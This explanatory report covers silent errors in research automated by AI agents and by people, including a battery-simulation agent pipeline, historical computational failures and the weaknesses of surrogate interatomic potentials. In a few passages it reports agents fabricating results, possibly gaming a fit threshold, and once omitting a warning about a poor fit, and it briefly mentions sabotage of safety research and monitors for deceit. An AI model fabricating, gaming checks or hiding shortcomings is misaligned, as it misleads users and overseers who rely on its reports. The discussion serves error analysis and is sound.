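# Silent errors in AI-automated research that relies on cheap approximations

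## What silent errors and cheap approximations are

A silent error is a mistake in research that produces a plausible but wrong result, with no sign that anything failed. The program finishes, the graph looks like those in other papers, and someone records the number. Scientists made such errors long before AI, but the problem is more pressing now that research agents (AI systems that plan and carry out research steps such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results) do much of the work. Like people, these agents save time with cheap approximations. A cheap approximation is a faster or less expensive substitute for the calculation, experiment or check that a researcher really wants.

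King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "agentic scientific system" for much the same thing as a research agent. This is software that may generate ideas, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results and draft the report, and it need not do any physical laboratory work. Following one case from start to finish is the easiest way to see how errors get into such work.

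### A pipeline from question to claim

A pipeline is a chain of research steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. For example, in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents called Paimon and asked it how quickly lithium ions spread through the liquid inside a battery. Paimon answers using molecular dynamics, a kind of simulation that computes the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny step, and repeats this a million times or more.

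One agent, the orchestrator, reads a written procedure and hands out subtasks to other agents, each of which operates one scientific program. They pack solvent molecules and a lithium salt into a simulated box of about a thousand atoms and let the box settle to its natural density at room temperature. From the last stretch of that run they pick the single frame whose density lies closest to the average, and they start the main run there. The main run follows the lithium ions for 1.1 billionths of a second. Over such a time the squared distance that an ion strays from its starting point grows, on average, in proportion to the time elapsed:

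⟨|r(t) − r(0)|²⟩ ≈ 6Dt

Here r(t) is the ion's position at time t and D is the diffusivity, the number the user asked for. An agent fits a straight line to the data and calculates D from the slope, and the orchestrator reports it. The whole process takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor.

The settled density, the chosen frame and the table of distances are intermediate results, meaning outputs of one step that later steps take as given. A reader of the final claim, that lithium diffuses at a certain rate in this solvent, sees none of them.

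### Where the pipeline saves effort

The forces between atoms come from the quantum mechanics of their electrons. The usual way to compute them, density functional theory, is far too slow to simulate a thousand atoms for a million steps. Paimon therefore uses SevenNet-0, a neural network that was trained on such calculations and gives similar forces in a small fraction of the time. SevenNet-0 is a surrogate model, a fast model that researchers fit to the outputs of a slower simulation or experiment and then use in its place. The slower method is called the reference. The term is relative, since density functional theory is itself an approximation, and a measurement on the real liquid could serve as the reference for both methods.

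A reduced calculation uses the same equations as the full one but does less computation, for example by working at a smaller scale or with fewer runs. A weather model can use a coarser grid, and a laboratory can try out a training method on a small model before training a large one. In the battery example, a thousand atoms represent a whole liquid, and one short run replaces several long ones. Paimon's test users had asked for a "quick" simulation and told the agents that a single run would be enough. As a safeguard, the written procedure says the agents should extend the run by another billionth of a second if the straight line fits the data poorly (an R² below 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit).

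An unchecked intermediate result is also a kind of approximation, though people don't usually think of it that way, because assuming that a number is right takes the place of checking it. In some tests, the agent that analyses the simulations read an earlier log file under a wrong assumption and picked the wrong frame. A main run that starts from that frame has the wrong density throughout but still runs normally.

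Silent errors also occur in mathematics, which has no time steps and no surrogate for a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

An approximation can be false without causing an error, and Paimon's procedure includes an example. Hydrogen is the lightest atom and vibrates the fastest, which forces the simulation to take small time steps. While the simulation box settles, the agents give every hydrogen atom the mass of tritium, about three times its true mass, so that they can take steps twice as long. This is legitimate because in classical mechanics the average arrangement of atoms at a given temperature does not depend on their masses. How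 fast the atoms move does depend on mass, so the agents restore the true value before they measure diffusion. If an agent left the heavier mass in place, the code that sets it would be the same, but the reported diffusivity would be for a heavier liquid than the one the user asked about.

### Benign, loud and silent

Park and colleagues sort their agents' mistakes by how harmful and how visible they are. They use the example of the time step, the interval by which the simulation moves the atoms forward, measured in femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second).

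Suppose an agent is told to run a simulation with a timestep of 2 femtoseconds. If it uses 1 instead, the error is benign, because the simulation needs twice as many steps but the physics stays valid. If it uses 10, the simulation crashes at once. This is a loud error, one made obvious by a crash or a clearly impossible result. If it uses 3, the error is silent, because the simulation runs to the end and produces ordinary-looking data even though the thermodynamics is wrong.

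Some textbook arithmetic shows why 3 should be so much more treacherous than 10. A bond between carbon and hydrogen vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds. Treat it as a perfect spring with true frequency ω. The usual stepping method, Verlet integration, with a time step Δt, then gives a vibration with a slightly different frequency ω′, where

cos(ω′Δt) = 1 − (ωΔt)²/2

With a step of 1 femtosecond, the simulated bond vibrates about 1% too fast. The error grows to about 6% at 2 femtoseconds and 19% at 3. Beyond roughly 3.5 femtoseconds, the right-hand side drops below −1 and the equation has no real solution, so the atoms swing wider at every step until the program fails. A 3-femtosecond step is just inside that limit, so the program keeps running but gives a badly wrong answer. The thresholds depend on the substance and the masses, and Park and colleagues describe the categories as a continuous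 spectrum.

A larger mistake therefore doesn't always do more harm in practice. A result that is off by half may go unnoticed and be published, whereas one that is off by a factor of five is likely to be caught after wasting an afternoon.

Whether an error is silent also depends on what the agent tells the user. In several full runs of the battery task, the straight-line fit fell slightly short of the 0.97 rule. The orchestrator extended the run three times, as the procedure required. In three other cases it reported the number without extending the run, but explained that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run. The human graders counted this as benign. Once, with much the same physics, it reported such a number without the explanation, and the graders called the error silent because the user had no way of knowing about the poor fit.

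Park and colleagues write that silent errors can only be caught by inspecting the simulation script, which seems a little too strong. Their own tests also compare the agents' numbers with answers worked out in advance, and this exposes a wrong diffusivity without anyone opening the script. But the comparison requires a trusted answer, and in new research there usually isn't one.

### Errors that repetition cannot cure

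Repeating a calculation and averaging the results reduces random error, which scatters results in both directions, but not bias, which is an error in the same direction each time. If each run returns the true value plus a bias b plus random scatter of typical size σ, the average of n independent runs still has the full bias b, while its scatter shrinks to σ/√n.

In an invented example, the true diffusivity is 1.00 in some unit, the surrogate model makes the ions 10% too mobile, and single runs scatter by about 0.20. One run might give 0.95 or 1.25, and a sensible researcher would distrust it. Averaging a hundred runs gives about 1.10 with an uncertainty of 0.02, a precise result that all but rules out the true value. Averaging also doesn't remove the error from a time step of 3 femtoseconds, because every run that uses it is distorted in the same way.

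Engineers who work with simulations distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the computer carried out the intended equations or procedure correctly. Using the wrong time step is a verification failure. So is generated code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, which *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the stages of research, lists among the weaknesses of current systems. Validation means checking whether the equations or procedure describe the real thing well enough for the purpose. If SevenNet-0 miscalculates the attraction between lithium and the solvent, the answer can be wrong even when every script is correct.

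It is easy to mistake following a procedure correctly for getting a physically accurate result. The diffusivities that Paimon reported fell in the same range as those in an earlier simulation study, which had supplied the written procedure. This is good evidence that the agents followed the procedure, but weaker evidence about lithium in a real solvent, because the earlier study used the same surrogate model.

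### Errors that nobody intends

Fabrication, score gaming and sabotage can also put a wrong number into a paper, and people often discuss them together with silent errors.

An agent fabricates when it reports results that it did not obtain. Kong and colleagues find that even the most advanced language models still do this under pressure to deliver. In Paimon, two reviewing models read the record of each subtask. Work with an ordinary mistake goes back for correction, but the subtask fails outright if either reviewer concludes that an agent knew it had failed and made up results to get past the automatic checks.

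Score gaming is subtler because the numbers can be real. For example, an agent could try one stretch of the data after another until the straight line passes the 0.97 rule. This would satisfy the test meant to show that the simulation had finished, without bringing the simulation any closer to finishing.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) studies "undetected systematic errors", which can arise even when no AI system is scheming. In research on making AI systems safe, such errors could leave people confident that an unsafe system is safe. The paper sets aside sabotage, in which an AI system with aims of its own spoils the research on purpose.

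This report is about errors that nobody intends. An agent that knows its result is wrong, or is aiming at something other than a right answer, may report the same wrong number, but the safeguards that could work are different. A monitor that looks for deceit in an agent's reasoning may catch a fabricator, but it will find little in the record of an agent that misread a log file and carried on in good faith. The line between intended and unintended errors is not always sharp. When Paimon's orchestrator stopped short of a finished simulation, it cited the user's wish for a quick one. One of those runs lacked a warning, and although it makes no difference to the user, it is hard to say whether the orchestrator overlooked the warning or left it out for convenience.

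### How much research agents now do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' output had increased in all six since January, though high-level planning was still a minimal part of it.

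The company published new figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The rates differ greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise could reflect both better agents and better delegation.

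These rates measure success as OpenAI estimates it, which is different from correctness. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome it could not establish. The November comparison used an updated method. A silent error that both the researcher and the classifier missed could be counted as a success in figures like these.

The agents also produce more work in a day than a researcher has time to read. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 45 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, and more than two thirds of the researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Kong and colleagues cite two systems from outside the large companies, one that writes complete research papers for about $15 each and another that produced a hundred papers in 228 hours.

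When people helped with tasks, they also did some checking. According to OpenAI's September post, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. Each intervention gave someone a chance to notice an odd intermediate result. When an agent finishes a task unaided, nobody has that chance until the end.

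## Hidden errors in computational science done by people

People can miss a silent error even when they are involved at every step. Some scientists and engineers who wrote and ran their own code relied on wrong numbers for years. A few well-documented cases give a rough baseline.

### A concrete wall that failed at 65 metres

On August 23, 1991, engineers were lowering the hollow concrete base of a new gas platform, Sleipner A, into a Norwegian fjord to mount the deck on it. A wall gave way, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the loss was about $700 million.

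The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces on each one. They divided the whole base into 23,000 blocks, which was too crude for the tricells, the narrow, seawater-filled triangular shafts between the main cells. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), investigators for the platform's owner found that the calculated shear forces there, which push one part of a wall sideways past the next, were only 53% of the correct values.

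*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes a second error that made things worse. The building-code formulas overestimated how much shear the wall could bear. They predicted that it would fail under 120 metres of water, above the 105 metres that the safety margin required, but it failed at about 65 metres.

The design software checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. It underestimated the force and overestimated the strength at the ends of the tricell walls, so it left those locations off the list and engineers weren't directed to the places where the calculation was wrong. The formal quality assurance didn't catch the problem either, and the builder had already delivered eleven platforms of the same type.

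Yet the shear at the end of such a wall hardly needs a computer. If water presses evenly with pressure p on a wall of span L, the total force on each metre of its height is pL, and by symmetry each end carries half of it:

V = pL/2

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an association of simulation engineers, compares this exact answer with estimates from finite element stresses. On coarse meshes, the estimated shear just to one side of the critical section has the wrong sign. On the finest mesh, the estimates still differ from one another by about 20% of the true value.

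After the accident, a more detailed analysis of the wall by Collins and colleagues predicted failure at 62 metres. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder also tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause. Engineers designed the replacement with slide-rule-era methods because they couldn't wait for the software to be repaired. But a finer mesh alone might not have saved the first platform. The owner's investigators concluded that even correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

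In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) draws on interviews with the engineers to argue that, contrary to the usual verdict, there was no error. On this account, the rules left room for judgement, the team optimised within them, and its solutions passed certified quality checks and outside review. That is a fair point about blame, but the shear figure was still about half what it should have been. The account makes the case more worrying, because it means that a competent team doing its normal work can produce such a figure and have it pass every check.

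### Nine programs and one set of data

Most calculations never get a physical test as clear as Sleipner's. Oil companies, for example, map the rock under the seabed by processing echoes, and they can't go down to check the map. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, instead compared programs with one another. Competing companies had written their processing software separately and in secret, but much of it implemented the same published mathematics.

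*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes a comparison of nine software packages that processed the same survey data. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every adjustable setting. The main chain had 14 steps, and the researchers compared the outputs after each one. After only reading the data from tape, the packages agreed to about 0.001%. By the fourth comparison point, the average disagreement was around 8%, and in the steps with the heaviest computation it rose to between 30% and 100%. A data compression step reduced it to about 20%, but it was near 100% again by the time the data reached the geoscientist who would interpret them.

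Agreement had shrunk from six significant figures to one or two. Hatton's later retrospective, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, says that a company needs about three to position a well reliably.

Every discrepancy the researchers took back to the developers was traced to a fault in the code, and it disappeared once the fault was corrected. Some faults were simple counting errors that shifted the data by one or two samples. Different computers were not the main cause of the discrepancies, since a single package had given results that agreed to four figures on different machines. The faults had been there for a long time, even though the companies had quality systems and written testing policies.

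One reason is that all nine final pictures looked geologically plausible. Experienced geoscientists from outside the study regarded them as different but equally legitimate readings of the rock. The disagreement tended to follow features in the data, which made it harder to recognise than random noise. No single package was to blame, because different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps. A company that compared its result with a single rival's would have learned that something was wrong, but not which result to trust.

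Even if all nine packages had agreed, their shared result could still have been wrong. Each correction brought the packages' results closer together, but Hatton concedes that nobody could say what they were converging to, and experiments have shown that independently written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs.

### Protein structures from an inverted map

Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial transport proteins of interest for drug resistance. Crystallographers work out such structures from the spots a crystal produces when it scatters X-rays. The spots come in pairs that can differ slightly in brightness, and the sign of the difference distinguishes a structure from its mirror image. A program written in the laboratory swapped the two spots in each pair when it converted the data. This reversed the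 sign of every difference without changing its size, so the researchers fitted their protein models to a mirror-image map.

A sharp map would probably have revealed the error, because helices in natural proteins are right-handed and these would have been left-handed. In a blurred map, a helix looks like a plain rod, so a chain of amino acids can be made to fit with the helix turning in either direction.

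The error came to light after Kaspar Locher's group in Switzerland published the structure of a related transporter in September 2006 (Pincock, *Swiss Structures*). *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew the work on December 22. By then, other papers had cited the five articles 729 times, according to The Scientist. Chang apologised to people who had reached incorrect results by using the structures.

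Some researchers had reportedly been suspicious earlier. The day after the retraction, a member of a crystallographers' mailing list asked whether there had been warning signs. In reply, Terwilliger (2006) recommended an additional check for any structure where the experimental data are ambiguous, as they often are at low resolution.

### A script that depended on the order of files

The same program can give different answers on different computers. In 2019, chemists in Hawai'i were trying to identify compounds from a cyanobacterium by comparing measured NMR signals, which depend on each atom's surroundings, with calculated ones. They found that the answer from the published script they used changed with the operating system.

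A flexible molecule takes several shapes. The script averages the signals δᵢ of the different shapes, giving more weight to those with low energy Eᵢ because they are more common:

δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and the weights add up to 1. The script read its inputs from a set of files and relied on the operating system to list them in the right order. Not all systems sort files by name, so a weight could be matched to the wrong shape. In an invented example, one shape has a weight of 0.9 and a signal of 30 units, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a signal of 32. The correct average is 30.2, but swapping the weights gives 31.8, which looks just as reasonable.

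Chemistry World reports that the script gave the right answer on Windows 10 and a slightly wrong one on Linux. According to ChemistryViews, the chemists also tried two versions of macOS, one of which gave wrong results. The header of *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019) dates the original code to August 2013 and the repair to August 2019.

By then more than 150 publications had cited the script. Not all of them will have used it, and those that did may have run it on a system that happened to sort the files correctly. But chemists rarely state their operating system in a paper, so readers usually can't tell which results are affected.

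### A seven-year dispute over cold water

Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C. Some theorists think it then separates into two liquids of different densities, but this is hard to test in a laboratory because the water freezes almost instantly below about −40 °C. These theorists turned to simulation, and *The war over supercooled water* (Physics Today, 2018) describes the dispute that followed.

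By 2011 Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton and David Chandler's at Berkeley had both calculated how the free energy F of simulated water varies with its density ρ:

F(ρ) = −kT ln P(ρ)

P(ρ) is the probability of finding the water at density ρ, so each liquid phase shows up as a dip in F. The Princeton group found two dips and the Berkeley group found one. Both used the same model of the water molecule, ST2, so they should have got the same answer.

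Chandler and his student David Limmer suspected that the Princeton simulations were too short. Ice forms slowly, and partly frozen water could be mistaken for a second liquid. In *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2013), they warned that such runs can give deceptively small error estimates because the samples are highly correlated. They had described a plausible silent error, but it turned out to be the wrong explanation. The second dip was still there after the Princeton group made its code three or four times faster, ran it for longer, and repeated the calculation with half a dozen methods.

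The Princeton researchers asked for the Berkeley code in late 2013 but did not receive a working version until 2016. By then, Chandler had written in *Nature* that the scripts were available on request, and the Princeton researchers had appealed to the journal's editors. Limmer says he was willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to make it usable.

Jeremy Palmer, who led the search for the bug, found three or four suspicious places in about a week, but testing them took a few months. The fault was in a shortcut that sped up the Berkeley program. The program proposed new arrangements of the molecules by running short bursts of molecular dynamics, then accepted or rejected each arrangement by a standard rule. Before each burst, it set the starting velocities by swapping the velocities of atoms between pairs of molecules.

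That rule assumes that a rigid molecule has, on average, as much energy in its rotation as in its movement from place to place. For a target of 300 kelvin, the Princeton researchers found that the starting velocities corresponded to about 597 kelvin for movement and 3 kelvin for rotation. These average to the correct temperature, which may be part of why nobody noticed. But the simulated water behaved as if it were tens of degrees too warm, and at that temperature the two liquids merge into one. With standard starting velocities, the Berkeley code also produced the second dip.

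Three consistency checks from statistical mechanics easily detect the flaw, according to *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), a conference talk on the findings. Limmer still maintains that an unusual way of choosing velocities isn't necessarily wrong. That is true if the programmer changes the acceptance rule to match, but the Berkeley code kept the standard rule. Other groups have since confirmed the Princeton result.

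This work settled a question about ST2. When Physics Today asked Debenedetti whether it had also brought scientists closer to knowing whether real water has two liquid phases, he said no. The search for the bug was verification, and validation would have to come from experiments. Sciortino, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints on the location of the liquid-liquid critical point in water*, still call the idea a hypothesis.

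### Leakage in machine-learning-based science

Unlike the one-off mistakes above, data leakage is a silent error that researchers in many fields have made independently. Researchers normally test a machine-learning model on data kept out of its training, because a model can do well on familiar data just by memorising it. Leakage happens when information about the test data or the answers gets into the training anyway. The test score is then too high, and researchers seldom look for a bug when a score is high.

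Suppose a hospital has two scans from each of 100 patients, half of whom are ill. Researchers pick 160 of the 200 scans at random for training and keep the other 40 for the test. Suppose also that the model learns nothing about the disease and only learns to recognise individual patients. For any test scan, there is a chance of 160/199, or about 80%, that the same patient's other scan was in the training data, in which case the model gives the right diagnosis. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. Its expected score is

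0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

It would score 50% on new patients. The researchers could have prevented this by keeping each patient's two scans on the same side of the split.

Leakage takes other forms too. A model that predicts high blood pressure may use the patient's list of medicines as an input, which includes drugs for high blood pressure. A model that forecasts events may have been trained on data from after those events.

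Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 papers affected by leakage. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suspect that the true number is far higher, because systematic searches often find leakage in most of the papers they sample. The tally depends on which fields people have examined, so it isn't an error rate for all machine-learning-based science. Results also vary widely between reviews. One in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

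Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* reports that twelve of the papers they considered came with complete code and data, and that four of these contained errors. Those four were the only ones of the twelve that claimed machine learning did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage largely disappeared in all four. Besides leakage, weak comparisons with older methods can also exaggerate a new method's advantage, as they have for surrogate solvers for physical equations.

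### What peer review caught and how long correction took

Referees approved the Chang papers, the Berkeley papers on water and the civil war studies, several of them for leading journals. Errors that referees catch before publication rarely become well known, so these cases don't show that peer review fails in general. Referees also rejected Limmer's final reply in the water dispute, and most specialists would now say the referees were right.

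Still, these cases show that referees have trouble catching errors in code, because they mostly read manuscripts. Nobody could have inferred any of the four civil war errors from the text of the papers. Palmer says that nobody could have reproduced the Berkeley algorithm from its published description either. A referee who reran the chemistry script on Windows would have got the correct answer and missed the error. Sleipner's designers and the seismic companies relied on internal quality assurance instead of journal referees, and it also missed their errors.

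Researchers did find and fix all of these errors, as people who believe that science corrects itself can fairly point out. The corrections took about five years for the first of Chang's structures, six for the chemistry script, and seven from the first public clash over water to the published explanation. Most of that time passed before anyone had both a contradictory result and the code. Chang's group retracted its papers within about three months of the rival structure, and Palmer's team found the Berkeley bug within months of receiving the program, after asking for it for more than two years.

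Errors were also corrected only when someone had a reason to produce a second answer. The seismic comparison was possible only because commercial rivals had refused to share their software. Hatton complains that scientists, by contrast, tend to pass the same code around. Fixing the original error also doesn't fix later work that relied on it. The researchers who did that work have to go back and check it, as the Hawai'i team asked users of the script to do.

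These delays probably understate the problem, since they come only from errors that somebody found. Hatton cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults took more than 5,000 years of running time to cause their first failure. Scientific code that only one laboratory uses may never run long enough, or in enough places, for anyone to notice such a fault.

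## Where a surrogate model goes wrong

A surrogate model learns from a limited number of examples, and people then use it on cases that those examples may not cover.

### How researchers build and test a surrogate

Suppose an engineer wants to know the lift of an aircraft wing at many speeds and angles, and each simulation takes ten hours. Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, treat this as a problem of approximating a function. The simulation turns the inputs μ (here speed and angle) into an output x(μ), and the engineer looks for a fast function S such that

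S(μ) ≈ x(μ)

The engineer decides which inputs may vary and how far, say angles from 0 to 10 degrees, and then chooses the combinations to simulate. An even grid with ten values per input needs 100 runs for two inputs but a million for six, so engineers often scatter the runs instead. One common method, Latin hypercube sampling, cuts each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each slice.

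After running the simulation at all these points, the engineer sets aside some of the runs, perhaps 20 in 100. The engineer then picks a type of function, such as a polynomial or a neural network, and adjusts it until its outputs are as close as possible to the simulated ones in the remaining runs. The average difference between the surrogate and the simulation on the held-out runs is the test error. If it is small, the engineer replaces the simulation with the surrogate, which produces each result in milliseconds.

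### The error that the test cannot see

Let y(μ) be the lift of the real wing. The surrogate's total error then splits into two parts:

y − S = (y − x) + (x − S)

The simulation error, y − x, is the gap between the real wing and the simulation. The fitting error, x − S, is the gap between the simulation and the surrogate. The held-out test measures only the fitting error, because all the answers it uses come from the simulation.

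In a hypothetical case, the real lift is 100 units, the simulation gives 92 and the surrogate gives 91. Testing the surrogate against the simulation shows an error of about 1%, but the surrogate's answer is 9% below the real lift. A surrogate that gave 95 would do worse on this test but be closer to the real lift. Training on more simulation runs wouldn't help, because it would only move the surrogate's answer closer to 92.

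This matters for machine-learning interatomic potentials, the kind of surrogate that supplied the forces in Paimon's battery simulation. Developers usually test them on quantum-mechanical calculations of the same type as those in the training data. Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) call this circular in *UniFFBench*, and tested several potentials against the measured structures of about 1,500 minerals. UMA and MACE-OMAT, despite their very large training sets, missed the measured densities by 5.3% and 6.9% on average, more than the 2–3% acceptable in practical work. Some of that is probably simulation error, because the version of density functional theory behind most training data tends to make crystals slightly too large, and a potential that copied it perfectly would do the same.

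### What a good average can hide

Even the fitting error can be much larger than the test suggests in the cases that a study is about. If a fraction p of the test cases is rare, with average error e_rare, and the rest have average error e_common, the reported figure is

e = (1 − p) × e_common + p × e_rare

Suppose 2% of the test cases involve a wing close to stalling, and the surrogate is off by 20% on those and by 0.6% on the rest. The average error is 0.98 × 0.6% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1%. A paper can truthfully report that average, but an agent that uses the surrogate to study stalling will get answers that are off by 20%. If the developers then halve the error on ordinary cases, the average falls to 0.7%, even though the surrogate is no more accurate for wings close to stalling.

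Averages can also hide a bad output behind a good one. *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes a potential, UPET, whose forces matched quantum-mechanical ones almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. Its R² for pressure was −9.6, far worse than the 0 it would have scored by always guessing the average pressure. This is probably why the simulated material swelled in a way that no real material would. In the mineral tests by Mannan and colleagues, a potential called Orb finished every simulation and was among the best on density, but its errors for stiffness were above 80%.

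### Beyond the training data

Held-out runs come from the same range as the training runs, so they can't measure a surrogate's error outside that range. For example, a wing's lift rises almost in a straight line between 0 and 10 degrees angle of attack, but a typical wing stalls and loses lift at around 15 degrees. A surrogate trained only on the straight part may continue the line and predict about twice as much lift at 20 degrees as at 10.

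*Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure by testing five published potentials on compressed crystals. At 25 gigapascals, about 250,000 times atmospheric pressure, their errors were similar, at 56 to 68 meV per atom (an meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy). At 150 gigapascals, the errors ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom. M3GNet went from second-worst of the five at normal pressure to best, and TensorNet went from second-best to worst, so rank on an ordinary benchmark would have been a poor guide to choosing a potential for this pressure.

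The models also failed in different ways. With TensorNet, the crystals collapsed to a volume 31% off the correct one, which an attentive user might notice. MACE got the volume right to within 4% but the energy wrong by about 1,700 meV per atom, an error that is silent because the structure looks fine.

*Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (Loew, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) had already traced the decline to a lack of high-pressure training data. The design of the network also matters, since M3GNet and TensorNet learned from the same data but performed differently. De Breuck and colleagues trained their own model, Tuga-FF, on compressed crystals as well as ordinary ones, so it didn't have to extrapolate, and its error at 150 gigapascals was only 21 meV.

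Many surrogates report an uncertainty, which ideally would rise when the surrogate is used outside the range of its data. One common method is to fit several surrogates to the same data and measure how much they disagree. But ten surrogates of the wing may all continue the same straight line and agree closely on a lift that no wing has at 20 degrees. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an error bar with every prediction, has wider error bars farther from the data. The smoother the function is assumed to be, the more slowly the bars widen, and fitting the method to data from the straight part will lead it to treat the function as very smooth.

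Mannan and colleagues found no clear warning signs of failure in the mineral simulations. Small errors in energy and force at the start of a run were a poor guide to whether it would later fail.

Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, suggest a different signal. They measure how much of a new atomic arrangement can't be described by the main patterns in the training data. A high value is a reason to distrust the prediction, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the error.

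### Interatomic potentials that are too soft

A group of atoms is stable where its energy is at a local minimum, and the forces on the atoms depend on how steeply the energy changes as they move. Universal potentials, which cover most of the periodic table, were at first trained mainly on calculations in which atoms were settling into stable arrangements. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that, as a result, three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, underestimated the energies of less stable arrangements and the forces on the atoms.

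To find out how common this was, they simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 kelvin, hot enough to push the atoms up the slopes, and took ten arrangements of each. They then compared the potentials' forces with quantum-mechanical ones and fitted a straight line:

force from the potential ≈ c × force from quantum mechanics

The error is a bias, since c was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds in all three models. If the errors were random, c would be close to 1.

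It has large effects on the kind of question that Paimon's users asked. An ion moving through a solid has to cross an energy barrier of height E between one resting place and the next, and the rate at which it crosses is proportional to exp(−E/kT). Deng and colleagues checked 470 such routes for magnesium ions. The average error in E was 0.30 electronvolts for MACE-MP-0 and 0.49 for M3GNet, and most of the barriers were too low. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a barrier that is 0.30 too low makes the predicted hopping rate about 100,000 times too high, and a poor battery material would look excellent.

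Because the error is so regular, a little extra data can correct much of it. For one lithium compound, Deng and colleagues used a single additional quantum-mechanical calculation to rescale CHGNet's energies, which raised c from 0.86 to 0.97. However, the average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström, so most of the force error was not of this regular kind.

Newer models have fixed much of this. Guo, Gui and Wang (2026), in *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?*, tested how well models predict barriers for lithium and sodium ions. MACE had an average error of 312 meV with the older, valley-bottom training data, 148 meV with a broader dataset, and 89 meV with OMat24, which deliberately includes atoms far from equilibrium. OMat24 also reduced the error of SevenNet, the family Paimon's surrogate belongs to, from 262 to about 101 meV.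 The Orb-v3 models reached 75 to 111 meV, mostly through a better network design. These newer models are about as accurate as the quantum-mechanical calculations themselves, but an error of 89 meV still changes the hopping rate at room temperature by a factor of about 30.

When Guo and colleagues used modern potentials to simulate moving ions in battery materials and calculated barriers from those simulations, typical errors were modest, but none of the potentials ranked the materials correctly. Screening depends on that ranking, so the result casts doubt on their conclusion that the potentials are good enough to screen battery materials.

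Softening also persists. In November 2026, *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential* reported it for defects in a tiny flake of graphene.

A soft potential can also spoil the data that researchers collect to improve it. Wong and Yang wanted to adapt a version of MACE to a liquid that its training data did not cover. In one approach, they generated all the new arrangements with the original potential, calculated the correct energies, and retrained once. In the other, they retrained after every nanosecond of simulation, so that each improved version generated the next arrangements. Both approaches used about 50 arrangements.

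On separate test structures, the models from both approaches had almost identical force errors. But the energy error was 10.2 meV per atom for the one-step approach, which retrained the model once, and 5.8 for the other. In longer simulations, the one-step models also produced chemical reactions that don't exist. Simulations with the original potential had seldom reached the arrangements where it was wrong, so the new data contained few examples that could correct it. An agent that checked only the force errors would have had no reason to prefer either approach.

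### AI weather models and record-breaking heat

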